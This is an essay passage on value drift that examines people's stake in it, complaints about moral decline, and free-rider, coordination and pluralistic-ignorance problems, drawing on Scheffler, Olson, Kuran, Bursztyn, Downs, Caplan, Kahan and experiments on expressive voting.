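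So the distinction between means and ends doesn't settle how large a person's stake is. The commenter's rule about speed works when the new convention will serve a person as well as the old one did. If it will serve her worse, she has a stake even if she never valued the old convention for its own sake. The reply about ends describes another kind of loss, which may be real to the person who suffers it but is harder for others to measure.

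The man gains no influence in either case, and people in his position have often tried to escape the harm. Toleration of French Protestants had been shrinking for decades when Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685. About 200,000 of them left the country, although the king had forbidden it. Most of the others converted, at least outwardly, and some kept worshipping in secret. A minority in the Cévennes took up arms in 1702, so people with a great deal at stake do sometimes resist. But these rebels were fighting the soldiers who enforced the king's order rather than trying to change what the French thought of Protestants.

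### Caring about what happens after one's death

The claim that people have no stake in drift after their deaths assumes that they don't care what happens then. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler challenges this assumption in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the continued existence of other people. He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people would find this appalling and lose heart in much of what they do. Looking for a cure for cancer that will take fifty years to find might seem pointless, and perhaps so would writing a novel or studying history. Since the disaster comes after their deaths, people must care about more than what they will experience.

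In the asteroid case, people may be upset only because their children and friends will die young. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more people are born. He thinks this would be just as demoralising. Yet we already know that everyone now alive will die, and we carry on cheerfully enough. He concludes that in one important respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He also thinks that part of valuing something is wanting it to last.

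Critics have doubted both his prediction and what follows from it. Harry Frankfurt, in a reply printed in the same book, points out that people enjoy many things, such as music, that don't depend on anyone coming later. Susan Wolf, in another reply, suggests that people facing the end might find meaning in looking after one another. She also asks why it should matter so much that the end is near, since we already know humanity will die out at some point and this doesn't make us think our lives pointless.

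The philosopher Agnes Callard finds that last point more disturbing than consoling. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, she tells Robin Hanson that the thought of universal infertility fills her with panic and seems more horrifying than her own death. But if each generation's life has meaning only because another will follow, humanity is a pyramid scheme. The last generation's life has no meaning, so neither does the life of the generation before it, which was living for the sake of the last, and so on back to us.

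Hanson doubts that people would panic, since they tend to be more cooperative in real disasters than in films about them. He compares the pyramid scheme to a puzzle in game theory. If two players know which round of a game will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the game will end, they can cooperate throughout, even though one round will turn out to be the last. But Callard suspects that being far from the end only makes it easier for people to deceive themselves.

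He also replies that people can value being part of something that extends over many generations without thinking their own lives would be worthless otherwise. This seems to me a stronger point than either side's prediction about panic. He imagines a colonist on Mars who sees an asteroid destroy the Earth. She would be terribly sad to lose nearly all of humanity, but she could still think her own life worth living.

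Even if Scheffler is right, his examples show only that people want successors. Value drift leaves them with successors who care about different things. How much that matters depends on what a person's projects require of later generations. A cancer researcher needs only people who want to be well, whereas a monk who has spent his life restoring an abbey needs people who want to be monks.

Hanson gives the example of a grocer whose family has kept the same shop for ten generations, but whose children want to write software. Most people would think him petty if he disowned them, but nearly everyone would find some change unacceptable, perhaps their children becoming Nazis. Hanson expects our descendants to differ greatly from us, just as we differ from ancestors who would find our attitudes to religion and war disgusting. Callard answers that the ancients could not have foreseen what people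 would gain by giving up some of the things the ancients treasured. Hanson points out that these are gains by our standards, and the ancients might not have agreed.

Callard also doubts that our approval makes much difference to what later people do. Hanson says that if it were impossible to constrain future values, one could "just shrug", but he thinks future technology might make it possible, for instance if our descendants are machine minds whose makers can limit how they change. Even if a civilisation could one day do this, a single citizen can't, so it already makes sense for that citizen to shrug.

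If Scheffler's argument works, it gives an individual a larger stake in value drift. Someone whose work feels pointless because nobody will carry it on is worse off while she is alive, so she has a self-interested reason to care. If she merely wishes future people well, her concern isn't self-interested in the sense used here. Either way, she can't do much about the values of the people who will come after her.

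### Complaints about moral decline

People say they care about where their society's values are going. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether morality was changing, which pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said that morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019. Surveys of some 354,000 people in 59 other countries gave much the same result.

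Mastroianni and Gilbert think these people are mistaken. They found another 107 survey questions about how people behaved at the time, such as whether the respondent had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue. Pollsters had put these questions to nearly 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. If morality had been declining, the answers should have got worse, but on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in them.

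They suggest that people hear mostly bad things about strangers in the present, while bad memories fade faster than good ones. If so, people should see less decline in periods they can't remember. In one study, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.27 for the present, 4.96 for when they were twenty, and 5.13 for the year they were born. It was 5.14 for twenty years before their birth, so they seemed to think the decline began around when they were born. Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) describes a repeat of this study with 533 people, which produced the same pattern.

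The replication confirms that people believe morals are declining, but not that they are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* argues that the evidence against the belief is poor. Most of the questions about actual behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. In the one series that goes back to the 1960s, people were asked whether they were afraid to walk alone near home at night. Their answers hardly changed, although violent crime rose to about two and a half times its earlier rate.

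Another series shows the share of Americans who trust other people falling from about 45 to 30 per cent over fifty years, which Mastroianni and Gilbert count as negligible. The blog suggests that their statistic may make large changes look small, and arithmetic supports this. If trust falls steadily over that range, the survey year explains only about 0.8 per cent of the variation in individual answers, because people in any one year differ far more than the average changes.

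Astral Codex Ten also objects that the questions about behaviour leave out much of what people have meant by morality, including sex, marriage, religion, patriotism and hard work. An American born in 1940 who learned that decent people go to church and wait until marriage has seen church membership fall from 75 to 50 per cent and premarital sex become normal. By the standards she grew up with, morality has declined. This explanation fits the panel evidence well. If most people keep the values they formed when young while new generations acquire different ones, almost everybody who lives long enough will see a decline. The explanation works less well for kindness and honesty, which people presumably still value, so faulty memory may explain part of the pattern.

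In May 2026, 56 per cent of Americans rated the country's moral values as "poor", the highest share on record, and 80 per cent thought they were getting worse, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low*. The share who thought values were getting worse had been 83 per cent in 2023 and 81 per cent in 2024, so the unusual year was 2025, when it dropped to 66 per cent (Gallup, 2026). A country's morals can hardly change that much in a year, and some of these answers probably reflect people's feelings about the news or the government.

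Such complaints are weak evidence that people would give anything up to stop the drift. Telling a pollster that morals are getting worse takes a few seconds and commits nobody to doing anything. Mastroianni and Gilbert mention that in 2015, 76 per cent of Americans wanted their government to give high priority to "addressing the moral breakdown of the country". But each respondent would pay very little of the cost of that effort, and didn't have to say what the government should spend less on.

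Most people also do not seem to be describing harm they have suffered themselves. When Mastroianni and Gilbert asked participants about friends, relatives and colleagues they had known since 2005, the participants said these people had become slightly better. They saw the decline mainly among strangers.

People seem to mean it when they report a decline, since they still did so when Mastroianni and Gilbert paid them for accurate answers. Asking them for a week's wages to help reverse the decline would be a harder test, but it would not show how much they minded. A self-interested person who thought the decline was ruining her life would still keep her money if her contribution would make no difference.

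## What kind of collective problem value drift is

Large groups often fail to get something that all their members want. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) traced this to self-interest. A higher wage for a whole trade goes to every worker in it, including those who did nothing to win it, so each worker would rather leave the effort to the others. Olson concluded that the rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common good unless somebody forces them to or rewards them separately for taking part. He held that this is true even if they all agree on what that good is and how to achieve it.

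He gave a formula for when contributing pays. Applied to a single contribution, let V<sub>g</sub> be what it is worth to the whole group, F<sub>i</sub> the fraction of that benefit that goes to member i, and C what it costs her. Her own gain is F<sub>i</sub> × V<sub>g</sub>, so she comes out ahead only if

F<sub>i</sub> > C / V<sub>g</sub>

Suppose that 100 million people each stand to lose $5,000 from a drift in their society's values, and that each can contribute $20 to avert one 100-millionth of the drift. A contribution saves the contributor 0.005 cents and saves everyone together $5,000, which is 250 times what she paid. She gains by paying only if her fraction of the total benefit is larger than C / V<sub>g</sub>, which is 0.004. Her fraction is one 100-millionth, so the benefit would have to be more than 400,000 times larger for her to gain. She keeps her $20, everybody else does the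 same, and each of them loses $5,000. If they had all paid, each would have been $4,980 better off.

Whatever the others do, her own $20 saves her only 0.005 cents. An unselfish person might think it worth spending $20 to bring other people $5,000 of benefit, but the formula applies to someone who counts only her own gain.

This is usually called the free-rider problem, but the name is slightly misleading here. Cullity points out in *The Free Rider Problem* that it takes two forms, in which either a few people supply the good and the rest benefit without contributing, or nobody supplies it. The example is of the second form, where nobody can free ride because there is no good to benefit from.

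### Why small groups do better

Now suppose that the group has N members, each with $5,000 at stake, and that each contribution averts 1/N of the drift. A contributor saves $5,000/N, which is more than the $20 she pays if the group has fewer than 250 members. In a congregation of 100, she saves $50.

A larger group may still act if one member has an unusually large stake. In a congregation of 1,000, an ordinary member would save only $5 by contributing. Suppose one woman runs the parish school and would lose $50,000. Each contribution saves her $50, so she would pay for all 1,000 herself if she had to, and the other members would pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

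She would probably stop too early, though. If each contribution averts less drift than the one before, she stops when the next would avert less than 1/2,500 of the drift, because that would save her less than $20. That contribution would still save the whole congregation about $2,000.

Members of a small group can also bargain. Olson (2008) explains in a later article, *Collective Action*, that each member's effort visibly affects the others, so a member can offer to do her part if they do theirs. In a group of a million, nobody would notice if she withdrew, so she has nothing to bargain with. Cullity quotes David Hume, who made much the same point in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows that the project will fail without him, but a thousand neighbours can't.

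Real people are more cooperative than the formula implies. Richerson, Boyd and Paciotti (2002), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Commons Management*, report that people in economic experiments usually begin by contributing substantially to a public good. Their contributions fall towards zero as the game goes on and others hold back, but stabilise if players can punish those who don't contribute. A society might sustain a good deal of effort this way if people can see who is shirking, but it is hard to see who has failed to resist a drift in values.

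Olson thought his theory "not particularly useful" for studying religious and philanthropic groups, or communal ones such as families. This is a serious limitation, because much of the passing on of values happens in these groups. It matters less for the argument about self-interested people, since that argument doesn't cover someone who gives to her church out of devotion.

In one sense, culture also needs no contributions. Club Troppo's *Culture and language as public goods* argues that people maintain a culture as a by-product of dealing with one another, just as they keep a language alive by talking. That seems right, but it explains only why a society always has some values and norms, not which ones it has. English speakers keep the language going by using it, but none of them decides what it will sound like in 200 years.

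### When people want different things

The $5,000 example assumes that everyone would be better off without the drift. Four in five Americans tell pollsters that their country's moral values are getting worse, but they may not all have the same change in mind. Some may be thinking of falling church attendance and others of cruelty to immigrants.

Suppose instead that half of the 100 million people would lose $5,000 each from the drift and the other half would gain $5,000 each. A $20 contribution against the drift is now worth $2,500 to the first half and costs the second half $2,500, so society as a whole loses the $20. If 60 per cent would lose and 40 per cent would gain, the contribution does $1,000 of good on balance. So in an evenly divided society it is better that nobody contributes, though the members of each side may regret that their own side does so little.

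People may spend too much on such a contest. Individual citizens probably won't, because each still gains almost nothing from her own contribution, but a few rich donors or well-organised movements might. Suppose one foundation wants shops to stay closed on Sundays and another wants them open. Winning is worth $1 million to either, and each foundation's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one spends $250,000, the other does best by spending $250,000 too. Each then has an even chance of winning, and together they have spent $500,000. They would have had the same chances if each had spent only $10,000.

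Both foundations would prefer the cheaper contest, but neither can rely on the other to limit its spending. If one spent only $10,000, the other could spend $90,000 and have a 90% chance of winning. An agreement to spend less would help them both, whereas people with a free-rider problem need a way to make one another contribute more.

### When values work as conventions

People can also be stuck with a norm that they all dislike, even though none of them would free ride on a better one. Suppose the families in a town hold lavish weddings for $20,000 each, but all would prefer modest ones for $5,000. A family that held the only modest wedding would suffer embarrassment that it would pay $25,000 to avoid. Going first would therefore cost it the equivalent of $30,000, which is more than the price of a lavish wedding, so it holds a lavish one.

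If the embarrassment shrinks in proportion as other families change, a modest wedding becomes the better choice once more than 40 per cent of the others have switched. After that, each family wants to follow, and the new custom lasts without enforcement. This is a coordination game, unlike the $5,000 example, where a self-interested person would rather keep her $20 however many others had paid. The family is also losing much more than a fraction of a cent. Switching alone would cost it $10,000 more than going along.

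In a coordination game, a self-interested person has a reason to pay attention to her neighbours. A family that orders a lavish wedding after its neighbours have stopped expecting one wastes $15,000. But she only needs to know what people expect now and will expect soon. She has no added reason to study how the town's values will change over the next century, or to try to redirect them.

Conventions can involve conflict too. Suppose two religious groups in a country both want a shared day of rest, but one wants it on Friday and the other on Sunday. Either day would suit both groups better than no common day. Cullity describes Thomas Hobbes's problem of choosing a ruler in the same way. Everyone is better off with some ruler than with none, but people disagree about which one, and they may fight over it until they have none.

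Hanson's worry about cultural drift is about norms like these, which one person can't change alone. *Our Big Oops* compares them to the genes that define a whole species, which evolve less easily than the genes that vary easily among its members. This may be partly because nobody can test such a norm alone. If a woman starts getting up an hour earlier, she soon finds out whether it suits her, and her friends can copy her if it does. But a family that holds the only modest wedding in town learns what it is like to be the exception, not what it would be like if everyone held modest weddings.

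### Hidden preferences

Families might keep paying for lavish weddings after most of them had come to despise the custom, if each thought the others still admired it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of what others would think. Everyone who pretends to approve of a norm makes it look more popular, which gives others more reason to pretend. The pretense can end abruptly, because a few people who speak out may embolden others who privately agreed.

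The result is often that most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others don't. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for it in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives could.

In October 2017, researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average man knew 15 of the other 29 in his group. The men stated anonymously, on their phones, whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They also guessed how many others in the room would agree, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. Altogether, 87 per cent agreed. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

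Bursztyn and colleagues then showed half the men, chosen at random, how the men in the room had really answered. Finally, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Sign-ups were 23.5 per cent among men who had not seen the answers and 32.0 per cent among those who had. Nearly all the increase came from men who had not overestimated their neighbours' support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21.4 to 33.5 per cent.

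Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three-quarters of the men by telephone.

| What the husbands reported | Not shown the answers | Shown the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife had one | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The differences in applications and interviews are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in employment could be. All three also rely on the husbands' own reports. Better evidence about behaviour comes from a second experiment, in which a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work. The women could telephone people from home or interview them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Among women told nothing about men's opinions, 18 per cent chose the malls. Telling women that 82 per cent of young married men supported women's work outside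 the home raised this share by 15 percentage points.

To check whether the men only claimed to approve because they thought the researchers wanted them to, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an online survey of about 1,500 men across the country. They asked half of them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that they didn't have to reveal their opinion of any one statement. This put support at 80 per cent, almost the same as when they asked directly. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, also largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work. But it found markedly different patterns for views on how that work affects the family, so the misperception doesn't extend to every opinion on the subject.

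The Saudi results are hard to explain as ordinary free riding. A man who kept his $20 because spending it would avert only a 100-millionth of a drift would still keep it after learning that his neighbours shared his opinion. But in Riyadh, a chart on a phone changed what some men did, probably by changing what they expected their neighbours to think of them. Most of the men had already come to approve of women working before their behaviour changed.

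But providing the chart is again a free-rider problem. Everyone in the neighbourhood benefits from knowing what the neighbours really think, and the researchers paid to find out. A man could have asked around for free, but asking might have revealed his own view. In another survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found that men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives had the worst misperceptions.

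### When nobody intends the result

In all these cases, people are at least thinking about the norm. Values can also change as a side effect of decisions about something else. The economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay prompted by the loss of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. Travellers used planes, buses and cars in good weather and relied on the railway in bad weather. Bad-weather fares could not sustain the service, so the railway withdrew it, even though no traveller had decided that Ithaca should have no trains.

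Kahn's general claim was more cautious than his essay's title. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes him as saying that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market therefore produces 100x, it is "not necessarily true" that they would have voted for that outcome. They may have got what they wanted, and showing that they didn't requires further evidence.

The same thing might happen to a value. Suppose the convenience of shopping on Sundays is worth $50 a year to each of 10,000 people in a town. As more of them do it, more people have to work that day, families stop gathering, and eventually people stop thinking of Sunday as special. Suppose this loss is worth $200 a year to each person. Each shopper causes a ten-thousandth of it, so her own shopping costs her two cents a year and gains her $50. Everyone therefore shops, and each person ends up $150 a year worse off.

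The shopper faces the same incentives as people in Olson's model, but she is less likely to notice the problem, because she is thinking about milk, while someone who declines to give $20 to a campaign at least knows that the campaign exists. The shopper also has a reason to push the drift along, whereas the person who keeps her $20 just has no reason to resist it.

A vote on the final outcome would let people decide on it directly. But Living Economics, which applies Kahn's argument to the choice between railways and cars, warns that governments often fail to put the right big decisions to voters, because of special interests or a lack of foresight. A town can easily vote on whether its shops should open on Sundays, but hardly anyone could draft a ballot question about how the town wants to think about Sundays in fifty years.

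Competition between groups can have the same effect on a larger scale. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the spread of farming as a change that competition caused and nobody chose. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died, or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Jared Diamond has called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose the change.

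If he is right, a band of hunter-gatherers could have solved its free-rider problem, with every member agreeing to reject farming and keeping the agreement, and still have lost its land to the farmers in the next valley. Only an agreement among all the bands would have worked, and they had no way to make one. Assadi discusses several conditions that might stop such competition in future, beginning with a world government.

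This reading of the distant past is open to doubt, and Assadi himself calls it plausible rather than established. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says there are no memoirs in which people explain that they never wanted to become farmers. He also allows that farming may have been better than foraging. In that case, people might have chosen the change if they could have, even though nobody did.

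The evidence about health is also disputed. Many diseases mark the bones only of people who survive them for some time, so a cemetery full of damaged skeletons may contain people who were hardier or better looked after than their neighbours. And some foragers presumably took up farming gradually, because planting a few more seeds made sense that year. That would be closer to Kahn's travellers than to conquest, and the difference matters because a band that drifted into farming through its own small decisions could have stopped if its members had agreed to.

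Societies can sometimes resist competitive pressure. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, which he thinks makes them less competitive, and that religions and constitutions preserve decisions made long ago. He suspects that the freedom to resist this pressure depends on wealth and rapid technological change, and may not last.

Competition between groups can also protect values that individuals have little reason to uphold. Richerson and colleagues quote Darwin's suggestion that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe, but give a tribe an immense advantage over its rivals. They argue that this kind of selection works better on culture than on genes. People who move between tribes soon blur the genetic differences, but if they copy local customs, the tribes stay culturally different enough for one to outdo another.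 So competition may favour courage and loyalty while destroying a way of life that people preferred, because it has no tendency to favour what they would have chosen.

### People who cannot pay

Much of the effect of value drift falls on people who don't exist yet. If the drift in the $20 example will also cost each of a billion people in later generations $5,000, the contribution would save them $50,000 in total. They would gladly refund the contributor's $20 and add a large bonus, but they can't make her an offer before they are born.

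People living at the same time can sometimes deal with an externality by bargaining. A village downstream can pay a factory to stop polluting the river, or sue it, or stop buying its goods. Future people can do none of these things. A government could in principle borrow money to resist a drift and leave them the debt, but present voters would have to approve, and they could borrow the money for themselves instead. Children can reward their parents by looking after them in old age, which gives parents some reason to please the next generation, but the people who will be alive in 200 years can't reward anyone now.

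So living people could stop free riding on one another and still do nothing for posterity. Cullity makes this point about climate change. If the rich and old pass the harms of their consumption on to younger and later people, they are no worse off than if they had all restrained themselves, so they have no common interest in restraint. He therefore says that, for individuals, the situation is not a collective action problem but something worse.

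Climate change does damage that nearly everyone considers bad, such as flooding houses, but people who grow up with the new values that drift produces may prefer those values to ours. If our descendants could send money back in time, some of them might pay us to let the drift continue. So it isn't clear that future people as a group are victims of value drift, although some changes, such as a return to slavery, would plainly have victims.

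### How to tell which problem a drift poses

A few questions will usually show which of these structures is at work. A single drift may have more than one.

1. If everyone affected knew where the drift was leading, would nearly all of them prefer the same alternative? If not, it is at least partly a contest.
2. If nearly everyone else already lived by the better norm, would a self-interested person want to live by it too? If so, it is a coordination game. It is then worth comparing what people say anonymously with what they think others would say, since they may already agree. If she would still rather leave the better norm to everyone else, it is a free-rider problem, whether she is refusing to contribute or just shopping for milk.
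3. If a whole society agreed to reject the change and kept to it, would societies that accepted the change displace it or draw away its members? If so, competition is driving the drift, and the society can't stop it alone.
4. Are the people who would benefit from resistance alive now? If most of them are not, even a perfect agreement among the living may leave them out.

In a town where the shops close on Sundays and everyone wants to keep it that way, a shopkeeper who opened alone would get all the Sunday trade but lose her neighbours' goodwill. If she values the goodwill more, closing is a convention and needs no law to support it. If she values the trade more, she and her competitors will open unless something stops them. Value drift can move the town from the first case to the second. As fewer people think of Sunday as holy, fewer will mind if she opens, until the custom survives only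 if somebody is willing to take on the burden of maintaining it.

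## How a lack of influence affects what people believe and value

People without influence have little reason to resist value drift, and their lack of influence may also help cause it. If a person's opinions about marriage or religion won't change how her society treats either, she can hold them for private reasons, such as comfort, pride or the approval of her friends. When millions of people do this, the values that spread are the ones that suit people privately, regardless of how they affect society.

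Economists worked out most of this reasoning for elections, where it is easier to estimate how often one person decides the outcome. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that a single vote in the 2008 American presidential election had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of changing the result.

### Rational ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have good reason to stay uninformed about politics. Suppose a woman would be $6,000 better off under one candidate than under the other. If her vote has a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election, voting for the right candidate instead of the wrong one is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. A week of reading that raised her chance of picking the right one from 50 to 75 per cent would be worth a quarter of that, while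 a week spent comparing mortgages could save her thousands of dollars.

A person with little political influence will still know something about politics, because she picks up information from conversation and entertainment without seeking it out. Downs also expected people to know most about the policies that affect how they earn a living, so a steelworker may be an expert on steel tariffs.

The same reasoning applies to values. A person could study what happened in countries that made divorce easier, or read the best arguments against her own view, but as a citizen she would gain almost nothing by it. She will have a view anyway, because she picks one up without effort from her parents, her friends and the films she watches. So rational ignorance implies that people mostly hold and pass on values they have never examined. This fits Hanson's account, in which the public adopts new norms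 from a few persuasive activists.

Rational ignorance, or staying uninformed because one's opinion has little influence, doesn't explain why most people hold their moral opinions so firmly. People who know they are uninformed should be tentative.

### Expressive voting

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky offered an explanation of that conviction in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They argued that people vote largely to affirm who they are and what they stand for. Brennan and James Buchanan had earlier compared voters to sports fans, who cheer to show loyalty and not because they think the noise will win the match.

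The satisfaction of cheering doesn't depend on the size of the crowd, whereas the chance of being pivotal shrinks as the electorate grows. Gordon Tullock had described what this could lead to in 1971. Suppose a man would rather keep $100 than give it to charity, but would get satisfaction worth 50 cents from voting to tax everyone $100 for that charity. The vote costs him $100 only if it is pivotal. If p is the chance of that, he votes for the tax when

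p × $100 < $0.50

which means when he has less than one chance in 200 of deciding the result. In a large electorate, everybody might vote for a donation that nobody would have made alone.

The charity gains in this case, but expressive voters can also get a result they all regret. Tyran and Wagner mention Britons who voted to leave the European Union out of patriotism or protest and said afterwards they would have voted to remain if they had thought leaving was a real possibility.

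Some people vote even when they can't affect the result. In French presidential elections, voters in some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. According to Tyran and Wagner, knowing the exit polls reduced turnout there by only about 11 per cent. Those who still voted may have been expressing something or felt a duty to vote.

A secret ballot every few years is an odd way to show who one is, and Tyran and Wagner suggest that researchers should pay more attention to people who want to show their values to others. People can often do so outside elections. A woman who thinks divorce is a sin, or that it is a private matter, can say so at dinner and get her friends' approval right away.

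### Rational irrationality

The economist Bryan Caplan thought voters were less clear-headed than either theory implied. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he pointed out that if voters were merely ignorant, their mistakes would be scattered and largely cancel out. Instead, most people make the same mistakes about some subjects, such as underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. He argued that people enjoy certain beliefs and indulge in them more when being wrong harms them less, which he called rational irrationality.

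For example, a man may like to believe that foreigners make shoddy goods. He has a reason to check this belief when he buys a car, because if he is wrong he may pay more for a worse one. But if the belief leads him to vote for a tariff, his error has practically no effect on him. Caplan thought that people examine a pleasant idea less carefully when little depends on it, without consciously calculating the consequences.

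An expressive voter might know that a tariff will make his country poorer and still vote for it out of patriotism, while Caplan's voter sincerely thinks it will make the country richer.

These motives are hard to separate in practice. In *Self-Signaling in Moral Voting*, Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues surveyed voters about a Swiss proposal to subsidise farmers who let their cattle keep their horns. People who saw a message that made a "yes" vote a stronger sign of being a moral person became more likely to say they would vote for the proposal, and agreed more with the arguments in its favour. So the wish to feel moral seems to have affected both their beliefs and how they planned to vote.

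In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. This suggests that some apparent differences in belief are only expressions of party loyalty. But Caplan could reply that the payments gave people a reason to think harder.

### When there is no error to correct

Nobody could run that experiment on values, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. A buyer who misjudges foreign cars ends up with a bad car, but if he comes to think that he owes nothing to strangers, he may not be making a mistake that events could reveal to him. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths, but even if there are, he faces no penalty for getting them wrong.

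Values put a different burden on the individual, who has to live by them. Someone who believes in a duty to help strangers spends time on it, but her belief adds almost nothing to the help she receives. If her friends don't much care whether she holds the belief, she is better off without it, though everyone may be worse off once it has disappeared.

The Sunday shoppers were in the same position, but they could look back and regret the change. People who no longer believe in helping strangers may not regret it, because they may think their grandparents were soft and count only the time they save. An economist who says that voters have harmed themselves with a foolish tariff can appeal to their lasting wish to be richer. A similar argument may fail when values change, because people may no longer want what they have lost.

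Many values rest partly on factual beliefs, so the contrast between the two isn't complete. Someone who condemns divorce because she thinks it harms children may be wrong about the harm. Downs's and Caplan's theories apply directly to that part of her view.

### Climate change and the opinions of one's friends

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues have studied factual beliefs about climate change, which work much like values. On the website of their Cultural Cognition Project, they argue that an ordinary person's mistake about climate change has no effect on the risks she faces, since nothing she does as a voter or consumer matters enough. But if she disagrees with her friends about it, they may shun her. She therefore gains by holding her group's view, though the public as a whole loses by failing to agree on the evidence. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2011) call this *The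 Tragedy of the Risk-Perception Commons*, after the story of herders who each gain by adding another cow to a shared pasture and together ruin it.

They published their main evidence in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10, and tested them with eight questions about basic science and fourteen about numerical reasoning. They also measured their cultural outlook. "Hierarchical individualists" respect rank and think people should look after themselves, while "egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective provision.

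People who scored higher on the tests of science literacy and numeracy were very slightly less worried about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance caused the dispute over climate change, the people with the highest scores should have been the most worried. The two cultural groups were also furthest apart among people with the highest scores. Hierarchical individualists who knew more science were less worried, and egalitarian communitarians who knew more were slightly more worried.

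This result doesn't establish the motive that Kahan and colleagues propose, because well-informed people may follow the news more closely and know better what their own side's experts say. If the two sides trust different experts, both could be sincerely trying to find the truth.

Later research has confirmed the survey pattern more than it has confirmed the explanation. In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in the General Social Survey that Americans with more scientific knowledge were more divided over climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research, but found little such division over genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Kahan's group had reported an experiment in which people who were good with numbers showed more political bias when they read a table of data about gun control. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated this experiment with a plan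 they had registered in advance, and found no clear evidence that skill with numbers made the bias worse. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2023) found that, across a wide range of scientific controversies, better reasoners usually held more pro-scientific beliefs, whatever their politics.

So it is doubtful that cleverness generally makes people more partisan. The argument about value drift depends only on the weaker claim that a person's friends can reward or punish her for her opinion about climate change, even though that opinion has almost no effect on the climate. She may come to believe what she says, unlike people who hide their preferences and only pretend to agree.

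In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan argues that people form beliefs about climate change partly to make use of what scientists know. A farmer who scoffs at climate change among his friends may still buy drought-resistant seed. His view of divorce is less likely to face such a practical test unless his own marriage is in trouble, so his friends' opinions may influence it even more. Their influence can also slow drift, because a group that punishes dissent may keep its values long after outsiders have abandoned them.

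### Whether people vote more morally when their votes matter less

People without influence could drift towards good causes as well as towards whatever is selfish or comfortable. According to the theory of expressive voting, a person expects to sacrifice less by voting for a good cause when their vote is less likely to decide the outcome.

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, tested this with 104 people in groups of up to 24. Some members of each group could not vote. The others could pay a small fee to vote for option A or B, or abstain for free. B paid the voters more, while A was fairer and gave the whole group more money. The researchers picked one voter at random and carried out that person's choice, so a voter's chance of deciding the outcome ranged from 9 to 100 per cent, depending on the number of voters.

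Voters were more likely to choose the fair option when their vote was less likely to decide the outcome, but fewer than half chose it. When a vote was more likely to be decisive, selfish votes increased by more than fair votes decreased, which implies that some people who would otherwise have abstained voted for their own gain.

Tyran (2004), in *Voting when money and morals conflict*, found much less support for the theory. In classroom experiments, he gave 220 people about $10 each and asked them to vote on whether everyone should donate the money to charity. They also predicted how the others would vote. The theory implies that people who expected a lopsided result should have voted for the donation more often, because their own vote was very unlikely to change the result. They did not, but people were more likely to vote for the donation when they expected others to vote for it too.

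Other experiments have also given mixed results. Of the nine tests Tyran and Wagner counted, two clearly supported the theory, three supported it weakly and four did not support it. In one of the weakly supportive tests, 62 of 82 students made the same choice between keeping money and giving it to charity under all eight voting rules they faced. *Expressive voting and political ideology in a laboratory democracy* (Wiese and Jong-A-Pin, 2017) varied the size of the electorate and again found mixed results. *Counting on my vote not counting* (Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu, 2022) fits the theory better, because a charitable proposal got more votes when each vote was less likely to decide the outcome.

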